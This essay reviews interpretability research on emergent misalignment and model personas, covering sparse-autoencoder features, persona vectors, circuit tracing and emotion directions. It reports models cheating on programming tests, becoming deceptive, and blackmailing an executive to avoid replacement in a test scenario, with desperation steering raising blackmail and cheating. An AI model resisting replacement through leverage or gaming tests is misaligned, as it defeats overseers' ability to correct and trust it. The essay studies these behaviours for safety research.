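The toxic persona feature can reveal problems that an ordinary test misses. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. In the 5% case, the feature detected bad data rather than an imminent failure, since that model never misbehaved on the test. A GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests provides stronger evidence. It also scored 0%, but its toxic persona feature was more active than normal, and other tests showed that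 it had become more deceptive.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model in the study. Suppressing such features in the original model usually did much less to cause misalignment, so they seem to protect against bad behaviour, whereas the toxic persona drives it.

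This is a success for sparse autoencoders, which had recently done worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report that they made faster progress with features than with simpler representation engineering. They didn't have to think of a toxic persona beforehand, although they used questions designed to elicit the behaviour. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features remained in the top 100, but identifying them by their effects would still have required testing the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that the conditions were easy, because they already knew about the problem and the fine-tuning was brief.

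### A shared direction and persona vectors

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a misalignment direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting a misaligned model's average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned. Nadaf reports that removing the direction at every layer cut a misaligned model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at a single layer cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. However, all of these models came from the same starting model, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models share the direction.

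Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic started from descriptions of three character traits, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) names as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait they computed a *persona vector*, the same kind of difference, taken between prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. These vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's character, and adding or subtracting a vector strengthened or weakened its trait.

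Chen and colleagues also describe limits, which Nadaf summarises. Much of the vectors' success at monitoring came from distinguishing types of prompt. Steering against a trait at one layer during training did not always stop the model from acquiring it. Bad traits also tended to increase together, which makes it harder to tell which of them the training data had caused.

Soligo and colleagues could find their direction only after they had a misaligned model. Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in activity had to come from what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf then tested the directions in a model that learned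 from bad advice:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice without any other change | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Add the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. The intervention works less well as a remedy, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. It may have lost the ability to portray a bad character at all, and Nadaf did not run the test that would settle this. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

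### What each account predicts and misses

Features give a more detailed account of the behaviour. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. A single misalignment direction would miss these differences. Soligo and colleagues found separate directions for particular kinds of harm, but they had to choose the kinds first. The features don't fully account for the differences either, since no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature.

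Directions take much less work to find, and a persona vector exists before anyone trains the model on suspicious data. But knowing a direction isn't enough to predict the effect of interfering with it during training. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a model with 7 billion weights. Steering the model away from the persona throughout training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training overcompensated for the steering. Removing the direction, which sets the model's activity along it to zero instead of driving it negative, reduced misalignment.

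A list of changed features has a similar weakness. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B misaligned up to 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. However, only a fifth of the features they picked as promising caused misalignment, and how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, so the labels helped, but the researchers still had to test each candidate.

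Neither approach predicted emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues observed it. Both began with the behaviour and looked for what controls it, which is the kind of analysis Anderson expected to succeed.

### From a persona to a reply

A full explanation also has to show how a persona changes a model's output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced one harmless example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked about the square root of 27, the model gave the right answer if told to respond as a graduate student, but if told to respond as a preschool student, it said "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks.

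In the attribution graph, features for "preschool student" activate features for young children, although the prompt doesn't mention age. The features for young children activate features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen the path to "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributes to this path. That feature is inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona does answer. Strengthening it on that question made the persona more likely to refuse, as expected from the graph. Strengthening the first child feature also made Haiku say it was five when asked its age.

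The studies of emergent misalignment lack this step, which shows a persona acting through particular parts of the model to suppress an answer the model could otherwise give. But Anthropic traced only one prompt, and the persona came from an instruction rather than from training.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) addressed a problem that Vetter and colleagues encountered: similar-looking features can have very different effects. When a model names the colour of grass, two of its active features seem to represent green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the second has no effect. This is because the first connects to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. The researchers therefore expected the second feature to matter when the model was asked for green's code, and suppressing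 it did change the answer to the code for blue.

They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to have the effect. The score is

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1},$$

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the downstream connections improved this to 0.381, and adding the output words that each feature directly favours as well brought it to 0.355. The improvement is modest, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

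The method also helped to identify which high-level representation would control a dangerous behaviour. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail in a test where it normally refuses, and none of the others had this effect. A probe for desperation, without information about these connections, could not have shown which feature would do this.

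### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, who included some of the same team, worked from the top down in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They chose 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each one. To find a direction for each emotion, they took the average activity for its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

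In one test, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The final version recognised the test too often for the results to be useful. A small push towards "desperate" raised the early version's blackmail rate to 72%, and a push away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Pushes in the opposite directions reduced the rate to zero.

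Desperation also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The rate rose from about 5% to about 70% across the range of strengths tested. In at least one case, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone who read only the transcript would have missed the cause.

Another result comes close to a high-level law, which representation engineering has lacked. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and measured how closely the activation of each emotion representation tracked the model's preferences. For 35 emotions, they then measured how much steering with the representation changed those preferences. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.85, so the first, which required no intervention on the model, largely predicted the effect of steering.

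A little anger made blackmail more common, but more anger made it less common, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail. Someone who knew only that desperation encourages blackmail and calm prevents it could not have worked out these effects.

It is also uncertain how abstract these concepts are. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that simple averages of word vectors, which ignore word order and context, reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be read from text, even when the text never names the emotion. For example, a story about a desperate man contains many words that often appear near "desperate". This weakens the evidence from reading emotions, but it doesn't explain why steering with the emotion directions changes what the model does. Word averages also fit poorly with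 another of the team's tests, in which changing only one digit of a prompt, so that a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller instead of 1,000, made a direction for terror more active in late layers.

### The staircase and its missing steps

Together, these studies are a start on the "staircases" that Zou and colleagues wanted between neurons and representations. Autoencoder features included personas, which are high-level concepts, and downstream connections helped show which concepts a model acts on. Researchers also worked in both directions, using behaviour to select features and then features to predict behaviour.

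But the steps come from different models. Researchers found the toxic persona in GPT-4o, the preschool circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody has followed a single case of emergent misalignment from the training examples through the persona to the advice to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues say understanding how their features interact may require circuit-level work. Nobody has run a substitution test either, so the evidence consists of interventions and a few predictions.

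The biggest gap is between the training data and the persona. One proposal is that training works like an inference about who wrote the answers. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that its character is a malicious programmer rather than a careful one, and that malicious programmers write insecure code 50 times as often. After two insecure answers, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 50 \times 50 \approx 25,$$

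or 25 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user wanted insecure code for a security course, a careful programmer would supply it too, and the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but it would explain why the same code has such different effects.

Nadaf's evidence for this proposal is mixed. The first training step on insecure code moved Qwen towards misaligned answers about 7% more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose, but a step on ordinary chat pointed even more strongly in that direction. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The contrast that the proposal was meant to explain therefore did not appear in this model's behaviour.

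Other explanations don't require a persona. Nadaf describes one by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in which training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others with overlapping directions, as superposition would allow. Wyse and colleagues (2025) instead point to a stronger tendency to follow instructions, combined with a perception of hostile intent.

If personas are responsible, they probably form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for evil after only 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. A direction for humour had barely emerged at that early stage, so the traits do not all appear together. The early evil direction still steered the finished chat model, although its cosine similarity with the evil direction at the end of pretraining was only about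 0.3.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the texts that such personas come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or mocking writing on many subjects. They then fine-tuned models on this material in two forms. Human-written documents, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. Questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same kind of documents produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with 5% incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, these synthetic examples produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for synthetic examples based on random documents at the same training settings.

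Both the content and the form of the documents therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant, rather than teach a new one. They can't yet tell whether what matters is the question-and-answer format or some property of model-written text. They also searched a substitute collection, because the developers have not released the models' training data, and a document that activates a feature need not have helped create it. The direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining and see whether the persona changes, but they lacked the computing power.
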